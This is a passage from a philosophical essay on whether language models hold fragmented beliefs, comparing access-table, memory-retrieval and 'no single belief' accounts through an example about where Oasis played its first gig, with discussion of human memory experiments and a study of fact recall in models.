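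The argument also applies to language models, with little change. Anyone who thinks the model has no standing belief about Oasis, and only computes an answer to each prompt, still has to explain why one prompt succeeds and another fails. The weights are the same in both cases, so something about them makes it easier for the model to confirm the name than to produce it. Any full description of the model must include which kinds of question bring out the information.

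But a system can need an indexed description without having fragmented beliefs. An ordinary phone book needs one, since it's easy to look up a number from a name but not a name from a number, and nobody would conclude that phone books have fragmented beliefs. Elga and Rayo apply their account to agents who use information to pursue goals, and the recall gap doesn't show whether a language model is such an agent.

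### An access table for the Oasis fact

Elga and Rayo write their descriptions as *access tables*. Each row lists an *elicitation condition*, which is a kind of situation in which the agent has to make a choice, and the information available to the agent in it. Jack's table has two rows, one for when someone gives him a name and asks for the apartment, and one for when someone gives him the apartment and asks for the name. In the first condition he has the information that the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden, but in the second he has no relevant information.

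Their table for a crime witness looks different. In identity parades, this witness confidently picks out men with thin, bearded faces, but when she works with a police artist, she just as confidently describes a fat, beardless face. If we say she believes the man had a beard, we mispredict the sketch, and if we say she believes he had none, we mispredict whom she picks out. If we say she is unsure, we should expect her to hesitate, and she doesn't. We could say she believes both, but that would also be true of a second witness who picks out beardless men and describes bearded ones. The table distinguishes the two witnesses because it records which belief guides which task.

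Jack's row for the apartment question is empty, whereas the witness's two rows contradict each other. Jack could combine his rows into one picture of the world by adding the missing name, without giving up anything he already thinks. His recall is imperfect, but he doesn't contradict himself. The witness could combine her rows only by abandoning one of her two faces.

A model could fit either pattern. The table below gives one version of each, on the assumption that only one band fits the description.

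| Elicitation condition | Available with imperfect recall | Available with conflicting answers |
|---|---|---|
| The question names a band and asks whether it played its first gig at the Boardwalk | Oasis did | Oasis did |
| The question asks where Oasis played its first gig | At the Boardwalk | At the Boardwalk |
| The question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk | Nothing relevant | The Stone Roses did |

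Philosophers disagree about whether the middle column is enough for fragmented belief. In their 2019 paper, Elga and Rayo list imperfect recall, confusion and mental fragmentation separately, and they discuss Jack well before divided minds. By 2021 they count the person stuck on the crossword among fragmented agents. Egan includes Lucille's case among the main reasons for adopting fragmented models. The disagreement is partly about how to use the word "fragmented". However, calling a model's belief fragmented will usually suggest to readers that the model is like the witness, even if it only fails to come up with a name, which is a different problem from the witness's.

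The contrast is less clear when the rows contain degrees of confidence, as they do in the 2021 paper. Each row has its own probability function, so no row is strictly empty, and a rational agent in condition c chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to P_c. Suppose a model gives Oasis a probability of 0.95 when the question names the band and 0.20 when it doesn't. The second row then gives a probability of 0.80 to the answer being some other band, so strictly speaking the two rows disagree. But if that 0.80 is divided among many bands, the model has no particular alternative to offer. It seems best to say that two rows conflict only if one supports asserting something incompatible with the other.

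Expected utility also explains why a wrong name is ambiguous. Suppose the most probable band in the which-band row has probability 0.30. If a right name earns one point, a wrong name loses one and "I don't know" earns nothing, the expected value of naming that band is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40, so the agent should admit ignorance. If there is no penalty for wrong names, it should always guess. A model whose training rewarded guessing might therefore name the Stone Roses even though it has almost no information about the gig. We can infer from Jack's groan that his row is empty, but a model whose row is empty might still give a name.

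### Whether the model believes the fact

Under the principle that Elga and Rayo call Row Belief, an agent believes something if the information is available to it under at least one condition. This is a simple way to infer belief from an access table. Stalnaker relied on a premise of this kind, and Lewis later tentatively endorsed a similar one for knowledge. Under Row Belief, both imagined models believe that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, because both have the information when the question names the band.

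Elga and Rayo reject the principle. In their crossword example, one row assigns a high probability to the claim that "dreamt" is an English word with that spelling, and another assigns a high probability to its negation. If one row were enough for confidence, the solver would be confident both that the claim is true and that it is false. If every row had to agree, the solver would not be confident about the spelling of "dreamt" at all, merely because the word didn't come to mind during a crossword.

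Language models make the weakness of Row Belief even more obvious. Suppose a model answers yes to every yes/no question. If each question counts as a separate condition, Row Belief implies that the model believes that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, that the Stone Roses did, and that Abba did.

Elga and Rayo offer a heuristic in place of Row Belief, drawing on the work of Eric Schwitzgebel. We ordinarily associate a belief with a cluster of dispositions. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so, look there when they want a beer, offer one to a thirsty guest, be surprised if the fridge is empty, and conclude that there is beer in the house. We may ascribe the belief to a fragmented agent if the agent's access table predicts enough of the cluster. They don't say how much is enough, and they regard the relation between beliefs and access tables as too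 messy for a simple rule.

For the Oasis fact, the cluster might include accepting Oasis and rejecting other bands, giving the Boardwalk as the place of Oasis's first gig, mentioning the club in a short history of the band, concluding that the band first performed in Manchester, correcting a user who credits the Stone Roses, and naming Oasis in reply to the which-band question. If a model did all of these except answer the which-band question, there would be a strong case that it had the belief. Its failure would resemble Lucille's, and few people would say that Lucille had no idea what the child was called. If the model could only accept Oasis and reject the others, the case would be much weaker.

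The model with conflicting answers is harder to judge. It may do most of the things on the list and still answer "the Stone Roses" when asked which band it was. I don't expect the heuristic to give a definite answer here, and perhaps it shouldn't, because the access table already describes what the model will do, and a plain "believes" or "doesn't believe" would leave some of that out. In either case, two questions about a fact are too few, because a recall gap shows only that one disposition is present and another is missing, and the heuristic also depends on the rest of the cluster.

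### Patterns of behaviour or separate stores

Lewis left open whether the way people store their beliefs or the way they use them keeps those beliefs from appearing all at once. Later philosophers have developed both explanations.

Elga and Rayo use fragments to describe patterns in what an agent is disposed to do. They take no position on the mechanism that produces the patterns, and they deny that the rows of an access table have to correspond to parts of a mind. They see this as an advantage. Two aliens of different species could have completely different brains but the same information available under the same condition, and an access table would express what they have in common. An access table could describe a language model in the same way.

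Frank Ramsey called belief a map by which we steer. Egan prefers Seth Yalcin's image of an atlas, in which we use different pages for different tasks. Egan adds that we need to know when an agent uses each page, since two people could have the same atlas and use it in opposite ways. An agent can also use two pages at once. In an example Egan adapts from Stalnaker, a chess player plays expertly while sincerely giving his friends terrible advice. His moves and his advice must come from different pages, even though he plays and advises in the same room at the same time.

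Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, make the stronger claim that fragments are separate data structures in the mind, which cognitive processes can access independently. On this view, a contradiction within one fragment starts a process of revision, but people can hold contradictory beliefs in different fragments without revising either. They usually update one fragment at a time and can keep copies of the same belief in several. Mandelbaum and Jake Quilty-Dunn have argued more generally against reducing beliefs to dispositions.

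The two versions treat retrieval differently. Suppose a model names Oasis once the question includes the letter O. Elga and Rayo could describe this fact by adding a row to the access table. Bendaña and Mandelbaum would treat it as evidence about how the model organises its information, and their explanation would compete with others.

Much of Bendaña and Mandelbaum's evidence comes from experiments in which people act on contradictory information. In one, participants read 13 messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth said the room where the fire started had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and the sixth retracted this. Later, 90 percent of those who had seen the correction still referred to the paint or the gas when answering questions about the fire, although over 90 percent could recall the correction. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that people stored the original report and its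 correction in different fragments, and that questions about causes led them to retrieve only the fragment containing the report.

Another of their examples reverses the Oasis pattern, with people able to produce the right name but readier to accept a wrong one. Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that reading the statement that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots made people more inclined to judge it true later, even if they could answer correctly when asked what the skirt is called. This conflict is like the witness's, though it may not require two stores of belief. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people treat ease as a sign of truth, so a person who knows only that the skirt is a kilt could still be swayed by the sentence's familiarity.

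Bendaña and Mandelbaum also propose a mechanism that would fit the Boardwalk case well. They think that people search their fragments by heading, and at first look only at the headings, not at the contents. Imagine that you visit a café called Bar Bert, then hear more about it from a friend in another café, Cafe Cat. Mentioning Bar Bert will open the Bar Bert fragment, even if most of what you know about Bar Bert is filed under Cafe Cat. Similarly, a model might have learned about the gig from articles on Oasis and filed it under "Oasis". A question containing the band's name would open that file, and a question containing only the club's name would not. (*Belief Fragments and Mental Files* argues that files and fragments play different roles and that a model of belief needs both.)

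This explanation is attractive, but a single store indexed by band would do just as well. Bendaña and Mandelbaum acknowledge the problem in a footnote, where they see no important difference between two databases that the mind can open only one at a time and a single database that it can search only half of. They also say they have "absolutely no idea" how to tell poor searching from poor organisation. If so, the claim that there are separate stores is hard to distinguish from the claim that one stored fact can be reached only by some routes.

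Researchers can at least alter a language model's weights. If the model stored separate copies of the Oasis fact, an alteration might destroy the copy used to answer the yes/no question and leave intact the copy used to answer "Where did Oasis play its first gig?" But the same result could occur with a single copy if the alteration damaged only the yes/no question's access to it. The storage version of the view would need positive evidence of two copies, which a recall gap does not provide.

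### Belief relative to a question

Yalcin and Daniel Hoek have developed a closely related approach, in which a person believes something relative to a question. They treat a question as a partition, which divides the possibilities into non-overlapping answers. "Is Oasis the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" divides them into two groups, yes and no. "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" divides them into one group for each band, and "Where did Oasis play its first gig?" divides them into one group for each venue. On this view, a model may have a settled answer to the yes-or-no question and the venue question but not to the band question.

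This gives the conditions a principled basis, because the content of the question separates one condition from another. Two wordings of the same question divide the possibilities in the same way, so the simplest form of the approach predicts that rewording makes no difference. That prediction is risky for language models, which sometimes answer the same question differently when it is reworded.

Access tables also cover more cases, including those where the question stays the same but the action used to answer it changes. Elga and Rayo describe a patient with brain damage who can't turn a card to match the angle of a slot or say what the angle is, but who turns the card correctly as soon as she tries to post it through. In effect, the question each time is what angle the slot is at. A language model might fail to name Oasis in a one-word answer but mention the band when it writes a page about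 the Boardwalk. An access table can give these tasks separate rows, whereas an account based only on the content of the question would need something extra to tell them apart.

### Whether fragments explain anything

An access table that fits an agent perfectly might only list what the agent does. In *Against fragmentation*, Norby treats this problem as fatal. He considers a rule that a defender of fragments might propose: if you believe p, you will behave as if p is true whenever the fragment containing p is active. But Norby finds no account of what it means for a fragment to be active except that it guides behaviour. The rule then means only that when you are disposed to behave as if p is true, you are disposed to behave as if p is true.

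The defender could replace "active" with conditions that psychologists have found to affect retrieval. People are more likely to retrieve a memory if they have used it recently or often, or if something around them acts as a cue. Someone who can't name the capital of Oregon may remember it after seeing the letters "Sal". Norby replies that we could then predict what people retrieve from these conditions alone, so fragments would add nothing. He also doubts that fragments correspond to real divisions in memory. A picture of an octopus may bring back facts about octopuses but not about spiders, although the same memory system holds both. Bendaña and Mandelbaum can accommodate this because they allow almost any concept to serve as a heading, but they then risk having as many fragments as cues.

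A weaker rule would require only that a believer behave as if p is true in some circumstances. Norby thinks this rule fails to distinguish belief from other states. Suppose someone tells you that the man with the gold tooth stole their hat. You know that the tooth isn't gold, but you let it pass to keep the conversation moving, and for a few minutes you talk as if it were. You satisfy the rule, though you have only accepted that the tooth is gold and don't believe it. A language model that says yes to whatever name the user proposes may be doing something similar.

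Elga and Rayo answer the charge of triviality by limiting how finely a table may divide up conditions. The conditions must be fine enough to account for as much of the agent's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to describe it reasonably systematically. Their dispositional heuristic also helps with the case of the man's tooth, because going along with a remark for a few minutes involves only a small part of what we expect from a believer. Egan (2021), commenting on their later paper, is sympathetic but still concerned. He notes that some pairing of situations and information will always match what a person does, and asks what the extra constraints will be.

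It is hard to say whether a person's access table is systematic enough, but researchers can test a language model's, because they can ask the model thousands of questions and start afresh each time. Suppose they take 1,000 facts, three kinds of question about each, and 20 wordings of each question. A list of results would have 60,000 entries. An access table with one row for each kind of question about each fact would have 3,000, and each row would have to predict the answers to all 20 wordings. The researchers could fill in the table using ten of the wordings and test it on the other ten. If the predictions held up, the table would capture a real pattern. If each wording needed its own row, Norby would be right about that model.

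Coarse conditions also keep yes-bias from being mistaken for knowledge. The first row of the Oasis table covers every question that names a band and asks whether it made its debut at the Boardwalk. The information in that row therefore has to fit the model's answers about the Stone Roses and Abba as well as Oasis. If the model says yes for all three, no consistent information about a single band fits, and the row should be left empty. The model would count as knowing about Oasis only if the table had a separate row for each name.

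Part of Norby's objection still holds, because the word "fragment" adds very little to an account of imperfect recall. Davidson and colleagues found that as models process more text about an event, they become able to verify its outcome before they can produce it. One could say the information reaches the yes/no row first and the open-recall row later. This agrees with Egan's view that new evidence often updates some of a person's belief states and not others, but it doesn't explain why the information reaches the yes/no row first. And if researchers discovered that a model has the Oasis fact whenever the question contains the band's name, they could state this without mentioning fragments.

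The fragmentation view adds more where the answers conflict. Each of Lewis's two maps of Princeton gave him a coherent picture, which affected where he would point and which way he would walk. If a model has a fragment in which the Stone Roses played their first gig at the Boardwalk, that error should affect its other answers too. A researcher could open a new conversation and ask who sang in the band that made its debut at the Boardwalk, without naming any band. A model using that fragment should answer Ian Brown, the singer of the Stone Roses. If it answers Liam Gallagher, who sang in Oasis, it has used the correct information in response to a question that never mentions Oasis, and the which-band row of the table needs to be divided again. The more often that happens, the closer the table comes to the mere list of behaviour that Norby describes.

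## The view that one stored fact is reached by some questions only

If a model gets the Oasis fact right whenever the question contains the band's name, perhaps it has one memory that only some questions reach. Psychologists describe forgotten names in much the same way. They distinguish what a person has stored from what the person can retrieve at a given moment, and they look for the cause of a failure to retrieve in the cues the question supplied.

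### Available and accessible memories

*Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (Tulving and Pearlstone, 1966) calls information *available* if it is stored, and *accessible* if the person can also retrieve it under the conditions of the test. Someone who can't recall a word from a list may have lost it, or may still have it stored but be unable to retrieve it. To tell these cases apart, Tulving and Pearlstone gave people the same material to learn and changed only the test.

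In the experiment, 929 high-school students in the Toronto area each listened once to a list of 12, 24 or 48 words arranged by category, such as "four-footed animals" followed by "cow" and "rat". They were told to remember the words but not the category names. Half of them then received an answer sheet listing the categories, and the other half received a sheet of numbered blank lines. Students given the category names recalled more words from every list, although on one of the shortest lists the difference could have been due to chance. The difference was largest for the list of 48 words from 48 categories, from which students recalled about 35 words with the names and about 16 without.

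Both groups had heard the same words in the same way, so the difference had to arise at the test. Many of the words that the second group missed must still have been in memory. But a category name might have helped students guess, since someone asked for a four-footed animal might write "cow" without remembering it from the list. Tulving and Pearlstone checked this on a 24-word list where the cues had made relatively little difference. Students with cues wrote down 3.1 more words each, right or wrong. From published word associations, Tulving and Pearlstone calculated that guessing would make only 0.16 of those extra words correct, but the actual gain was 1.7 correct words.

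On lists with two or four words per category, the category names also helped students recall words from more categories, but not more words from each category they remembered. Students who recalled anything from a category recalled 2.32 words from it on average, whether or not they were shown its name. This fits well with Bendaña and Mandelbaum's idea that people search memory by heading, but it fits equally well with a single memory organised by category.

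Asking whether "cow" was on the list tests recognition, which is a form of probed recall. Tulving and Pearlstone therefore considered comparisons between recognition and recall "only partly relevant" to whether someone has stored enough to produce the word, so they used category names as cues instead. By that standard, a model's yes to "Oasis" doesn't show that it has the name stored in a form it could produce. It would be better evidence if the model produced the name from a cue that leaves it out.

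### What makes a cue work

Tulving and Thomson proposed the *encoding specificity* principle in 1973, which holds that a cue is effective to the extent that it matches the memory as the person stored it. Noba's *Memory (Encoding, Storage, Retrieval)*, a textbook chapter, adds that the cue must not match too many other memories. People looking for famous authors in a list of surnames may not pick out "Shaw", yet recall it when they see "George Bernard". "William" may fail to bring Shakespeare to mind because it fits so many other people.

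The which-band question could fail for either reason. If the fact appeared in training mainly in articles about Oasis, the model may have stored it in a form that a question about a club matches poorly. Or "band" and "first gig" may match thousands of bands, and the club's name may not be enough to single one out.

Even the answer itself is not always the best cue. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, Tulving had 16 people learn 48 pairs of words until they had gone through the list perfectly twice. They then failed to recognise about 10 percent of the second words in the pairs. So although recognition usually gives higher scores than recall, it isn't always an easier test of the same memory.

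Koriat (1995) describes the common *tip-of-the-tongue* state, in which people can't find a name but feel sure that they know it and will recall it with enough time and effort. The feeling can be wrong, since someone who knows a lot about Manchester bands may expect to recognise a name just because they recognise most of them. But people often do recover the name later or pick it out from several, as Koriat (2000) notes. What people can recall may also change while the question stays the same. In an experiment that Koriat cites, people studied a list and tried to recall it three times in a row, and only about half of the words were recalled all three times.

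### Why failed recall does not suggest divided belief

None of this requires more than one body of information per person. After students had tried to recall words without the category names, Tulving and Pearlstone gave them the names, and they recalled more words on nearly every list. They had nothing to retract, because remembering "cow" didn't contradict anything they had written. Elga and Rayo's Jack has nothing to retract either, but Lewis, with his two maps of Princeton, does.

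Even a wrong name doesn't have to indicate a divided mind. In an example from a Noba chapter, you meet Lyn Goff at a party, recognise her face a week later and call her by the name of another woman you met there. The chapter treats this as a mistake in recall, and few people would say that part of you believed she was the other woman. It would be different if you also addressed her letters to the wrong name and asked her about the other woman's job, because the error would then guide your behaviour as a belief does.

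A weakness of the retrieval account is that psychologists can observe only what people retrieve and must infer what else remains available. Noba also warns against thinking of memories as little packets waiting to be opened. People reconstruct the past partly from what they now believe, so "one stored fact" is a simplification even for humans.

Language models are easier to test than people in one respect, because answering a question does not change a model's weights. Recalling something does change a person's memory, which is why Tulving and Pearlstone drew few conclusions from their second test.

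### Ten questions about each fact

Calderon and colleagues apply the distinction between available and accessible information to language models. In their title, they compare missing knowledge to empty shelves and inaccessible knowledge to lost keys. They built a test called WikiProfile from 2,150 Wikipedia facts, with ten questions about each, and gave it to 13 models from Google and OpenAI.

They treat a fact as a link between two named things. The subject is the one that comes first in the Wikipedia passage, and the object is the other. A *direct question* asks for the object and a *reverse question* asks for the subject. If the passage mentions Oasis before the Boardwalk, "Where did Oasis play its first gig?" is direct and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" is reverse.

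One of their facts concerns Love and Money, a Glasgow band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Two of the ten questions use the Wikipedia passage, which breaks off just before Paterson's name. In one the model continues the text, and in the other it answers a direct question placed after the passage. Four more are open questions without the passage. Two ask for the bassist and two for the band, and each pair has one question worded much like Wikipedia and one in everyday language. The last four are multiple-choice versions of these open questions.

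Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the questions and used web search to discard any that seemed to have more than one answer. This check matters most for reverse questions. Many films have premiered at the Rome Film Festival, so a question about one of them had to include the director's name. If any question about a fact failed the check, the researchers dropped the whole fact. They also examined 237 facts on which the strongest models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 as faulty.

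Gemini-2.5-Pro marked the answers as well. (A second grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with it on 98.2 percent of a sample.) The score for a question q leaves out refusals and answers that are too vague to judge:

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

The study then defines two properties of a fact:

encoded: g(q) > 0.5 for **some** question that includes the passage

known: g(q) > 0.5 for **every** open question without the passage

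The researchers always test encoding with the model's thinking turned off, so that it can't work out the missing name from other facts. They test knowledge both with and without thinking.

### What "some" and "every" build in

Calderon and colleagues use different standards because they argue that a model must have stored a fact if it can reproduce it in even one suitable context, whereas solid knowledge shouldn't depend on the question's wording or which end of the fact it starts from. But the standard for storage takes the better of two results and the standard for solid knowledge takes the worst of four, which creates a gap even if the passage makes no difference.

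A model that passes each of the six questions with probability 0.9, independently of the others, would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99 percent of the facts and know 0.9⁴ = 66 percent of them. That gap would look like a serious recall problem, even though the model is equally good at every question. In real results, a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the next, so the true effect is smaller.

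GPT-5 passes both direct questions for 82.9 percent of the facts it encodes and both reverse questions for 74 percent. The study's figures imply that it passes all four for about 65 percent, so it can answer in at least one direction for about 92 percent. If answering in one direction were enough for knowledge, the share of encoded facts that GPT-5 doesn't know would fall from about 35 percent to 8 percent.

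A model that can answer where Oasis played its first gig, but not which band made its debut at the Boardwalk, therefore counts as not knowing the fact. That is a sensible definition of robust knowledge, but it doesn't mean the model can't produce the fact at all, and for GPT-5 this accounts for only a minority of the cases.

Calderon and colleagues check their threshold and find that the strongest models still encode nearly all the facts even when almost every answer has to be correct. This shows that the models don't pass the passage questions by occasional luck, but there is still a difference between answering some questions about a fact and answering every question about it.

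### Five profiles

Each fact fits one of five profiles, depending on whether the model encodes it and whether the model knows it with or without thinking. In an *encoding failure*, the model neither encodes the fact nor knows it. In a *recall failure*, it encodes the fact but doesn't know it, even with thinking. In *direct recall*, it encodes the fact and knows it without thinking. In *recall with thinking*, it encodes the fact but knows it only with thinking. In *inference without encoding*, it doesn't encode the fact but knows it with thinking. The study leaves out facts that the model knows without thinking but doesn't encode, which make up fewer than 0.5 percent of cases.

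The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for six of the models. The numbers after "Gemma3" are sizes in billions of parameters.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 1.0 |
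| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma3-27b | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Gemma3-1b | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, both frontier models when tested, encode 95 to 98 percent of the facts. They fail to recall 26 to 34 percent directly, and 11 to 12 percent even with thinking. Most of their remaining errors are recall failures. The profiles slightly overstate the models' performance, because a fact that a model knows without thinking still counts as direct recall even if thinking leads it to a wrong answer.

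In the Gemma3 models, access to stored facts improves with size. Direct recall rises from 6 percent of encoded facts in the smallest model to 47 percent in the largest. Calderon and colleagues conclude from the same models that making a model larger increases what it stores but doesn't necessarily improve what it can access. Recall failures also rise, from 13 to 32 percent of all facts, but this is mostly because the smallest model encodes few facts that it could fail to recall, and larger models encode more.

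### Rare facts and rewording

The researchers compared facts from the least visited fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth to find out which are hard to recall. Gemini-3-Pro encodes 94.5 percent of the facts from the rarely visited pages and 99.5 percent of those from the popular ones. It directly recalls 63.3 percent of the encoded rare facts and 84.6 percent of the encoded popular ones. The difference is 5 points for encoding and 21 for recall, so the researchers conclude that the model usually encodes rare facts but has trouble recalling them.

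This correctly describes where the errors come from, but it is weaker as evidence that rarity affects recall more than storage, because encoding is close to 100 percent and has little room to vary. Failure rates suggest the opposite. Encoding fails 11 times as often for rare facts as for common ones (5.5 against 0.5 percent), while recall fails only 2.4 times as often (36.7 against 15.4 percent). A fact that the model has learned weakly could pass an easy test and fail a hard one without any separate problem of access. The same explanation could account for Davidson and colleagues' finding that verification improves before open recall as coverage grows.

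Calderon and colleagues compared success on wording close to Wikipedia's with success on everyday wording. They ran 104 statistical tests, and none found a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. This fits the simplest form of the view that belief is relative to a question. The tests show that everyday wording is no harder on average, but they compare only overall success rates, so rewording could still change individual answers. A model could answer 1,500 questions correctly in each wording without answering the same 1,500.

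### The reversal curse

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to answer "What is B?", and called this the *reversal curse*. The failure seemed to show that a model learns a fact in only one direction. Calderon and colleagues list several explanations that later researchers proposed, including the way models learn to predict the next word and imbalances in the training text.

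The new results show a milder form of the problem. In open recall, every model except Gemini-2.5-Flash does worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, but GPT-5 still answers 74 percent of them. One reason may be that other texts can give the names in a different order from a given Wikipedia passage. An article about Oasis will probably mention the band before the club, and an article about the club will probably mention the club first. A model trained on both articles gets the fact in both directions, unlike a model trained only on "A is B".

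In multiple choice, reverse questions are easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues therefore argue that the reversal curse is a failure of recall. They reason that models must know the link in both directions, since otherwise they would do badly on reverse questions in any format.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a model could answer the multiple-choice question without having a link from the Boardwalk back to Oasis. It is hard to find a number's owner in an ordinary phone book, but if someone suggests four people, you can look up each of them and see whose number matches. The multiple-choice question likewise supplies "Oasis" as an option, so a model that can only get from a band to the place of its first gig could check each band in turn and choose correctly. Its success would show that it has the link from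 Oasis to the Boardwalk and can use it to judge a suggestion.

A model can also pass some questions by elimination. The researchers shuffled the four options so that a model that always picked the first would be right only twice in eight attempts. A model that guessed afresh each time would have less than a 3 percent chance of getting more than half right. But a model that consistently picks one plausible option will pass a quarter of the questions without knowing any of the answers, and more if it can rule out a wrong option.

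The Love and Money questions show how easily that can happen. The options for the bassist are Bobby Paterson, James Grant, Neil Cunningham and Stuart Kerr. Grant and Kerr belonged to Friends Again, so anyone who knows that band's line-up can reject them and has an even chance with the other two. The options for the reverse question are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue, but Friends Again can be rejected because the question already names it as the musicians' former band. Since the wrong options differ between the two directions, models might do well on reverse questions in multiple choice partly because the wrong options are easier to reject.

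Calderon and colleagues checked the gap in open recall more carefully. The encoding test and the direct question have the same name as their answer, so limiting the analysis to encoded facts could favour direct questions. They repeated the comparison with all the facts, and again separately for people, places and other types of answer. Reverse questions remained harder each time.

A model that completes a passage about Oasis with "the Boardwalk" has produced the name of the club, which is also the answer to the direct question. It hasn't produced "Oasis", which is already in the passage. So the encoding test meets Tulving and Pearlstone's standard for the direct question but not for the reverse one. If the model then fails to say which band made its debut at the Boardwalk, completing the passage is no evidence that it could have produced the band's name from any cue.

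### Facts that thinking recovers

Thinking can supply that evidence, because the model has to come up with the name itself. It raises GPT-5's success on encoded facts by 19 points for reverse questions and 12 points for direct ones, shrinking the gap between them from 9 points to 2. So the model has what it needs to produce the answer to many reverse questions. Thinking also helps Gemini-3-Pro more with rare facts (20.1 points) than with popular ones (11.3).

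In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovers 40 to 65 percent of the facts they encode but don't directly know. For facts they don't encode, it recovers less than 20 percent. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations:

- Thinking might simply make the answers more varied, so that the correct one turns up more often among eight attempts.
- The model might infer the answer from other facts, for example that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played.
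- Thinking might help the model retrieve a fact it has stored, perhaps because it writes about the band's early days and so creates its own cue.

More variety would increase the number of facts that a model gets right at least once, but not the number it gets right nearly every time. In the models trained to think, both numbers rose, so variety can't be the main explanation. In three of the Gemma3 models, which had no such training and thought only because the prompt told them to, the answers became less consistent. The researchers suspect that the training matters, but the models also differ in size and data.

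It is harder to choose between inference and retrieval. The researchers favour retrieval because thinking helps much more with encoded facts, and because these facts require no chain of reasoning. But they acknowledge that a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts from which it could infer the answer. For the strongest models the comparison also rests on few cases. Gemini-3-Pro fails to encode only about 40 of the facts, and thinking recovers about six of them. (Later experiments examine more directly why thinking helps.)

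### From completing a passage to storing a fact

The claim that recall is the main problem holds only if the passage test shows what a model has stored. The passages have a median length of 100 words, so they are much richer cues than Tulving and Pearlstone's category names, and a model may be able to guess the answer from some of them without having stored the fact.

Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by having Gemini-2.5-Pro reject passages that gave the answer away. If the missing words were "South Africa", for instance, it was supposed to reject "Airlink is based in Johannesburg". But one of the acceptable examples in its instructions says that the Panathenaic Stadium is in Athens and that, after its refurbishment, it hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of something. The answer is the first modern Olympics. Someone who knew those games took place in Athens could fill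 in the blank without having heard of the stadium.

The smallest Gemma3 model encodes only 14 percent of the facts, although it gets the same passages as the others. So most of the passages don't make the answer obvious to every model. This is somewhat reassuring, but a stronger model could make much better use of the same clues.

Tulving and Pearlstone could estimate how many words students would guess from a category name. An equivalent test would give a model passages, chosen by the same rules, about events after its training ended. The share of missing names it filled in would measure how much the clues contribute. If Gemini-3-Pro completed 5 percent of these passages, its 98 percent on WikiProfile would be strong evidence of storage. If it completed 60 percent, many of its supposed recall failures might be facts it never learned.

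Even if the model does remember the passage, it may remember only a sequence of words, as people can continue a song lyric without being able to answer questions about it. The second passage question partly addresses this worry, because the model has to answer a question instead of continuing the sentence. But a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either one, and both begin with nearly the same text.

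The test also does not show that the fact is stored only once. A model might complete the passage from a memory of the article's wording and answer "Where did Oasis play its first gig?" from a separate association between band and club. A single record would produce the same results. Calderon and colleagues define encoding entirely by behaviour, so in Elga and Rayo's terms they have added a row to the access table for questions that come with the source passage. The row is useful because it shows that a model can often produce a name that it fails to give when asked the question without the passage.

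The comparison with human memory also fails in one respect. Calderon and colleagues liken recall failures to the tip-of-the-tongue state, though they don't claim that models remember as people do. A person in that state knows that the name is missing. In this study, refusals and vague answers don't affect a question's score, so a model fails a question only if it gives wrong answers at least as often as right ones, which is more like calling Lyn Goff by another woman's name. It would help to know whether the wrong answers agree with one another. A model that names the Stone Roses eight times out of eight is in a different state from one that names eight different bands, but the profiles record both as the same failure.

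## The view that there is no single belief to fragment

A model might have no opinion about Oasis, just as a reference book has none, or it might have one that nobody yet knows how to measure. Both explanations so far assume that the model has a belief about the Boardwalk that is either divided or hard to reach.

### A book that praises pizza and pasta

Josh Batson, a research scientist at Claude's developer, Anthropic, compares a language model to a book in which pizza is the best food on page five and pasta is the best food on page 17. If someone asks what the book really thinks, the only sensible reply is "It's a book!" The comparison appears in "The new biologists", Will Douglas Heaven's article in MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026) about scientists who study language models as if they were aliens.

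The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* quotes the remark and links it to Anthropic's finding that Claude uses separate mechanisms to know that bananas are yellow and to confirm the statement that they are. The article concludes that expecting humanlike coherence from a model might be a category error. Batson is more tentative. He says it might be as if "you're talking to Claude and then it wanders off", leaving you with something else. That sounds more like several speakers taking turns than like a book. Each speaker could have consistent opinions, much as each of Lewis's two maps of Princeton was consistent, whereas a book has no opinions.

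The comparison also makes a missing answer unsurprising. A history of Manchester music might mention the gig in its chapter on Oasis but not in its chapter on clubs, and no reader would call the omission a failure of memory.

However, an author decided what to write on each page of the book, while a model gives answers that nobody wrote into it. Calling the model a book therefore doesn't explain why it succeeds with one question and fails with the other.

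The kind of book also matters. Nothing is wrong if an anthology of restaurant reviews praises both pizza and pasta. But if an encyclopedia's article on Oasis says the band made its debut at the Boardwalk, and its article on the club attributes that debut to the Stone Roses, an editor should correct one of them. The encyclopedia has no beliefs either, but people write it to be true, so a contradiction in it is a defect.

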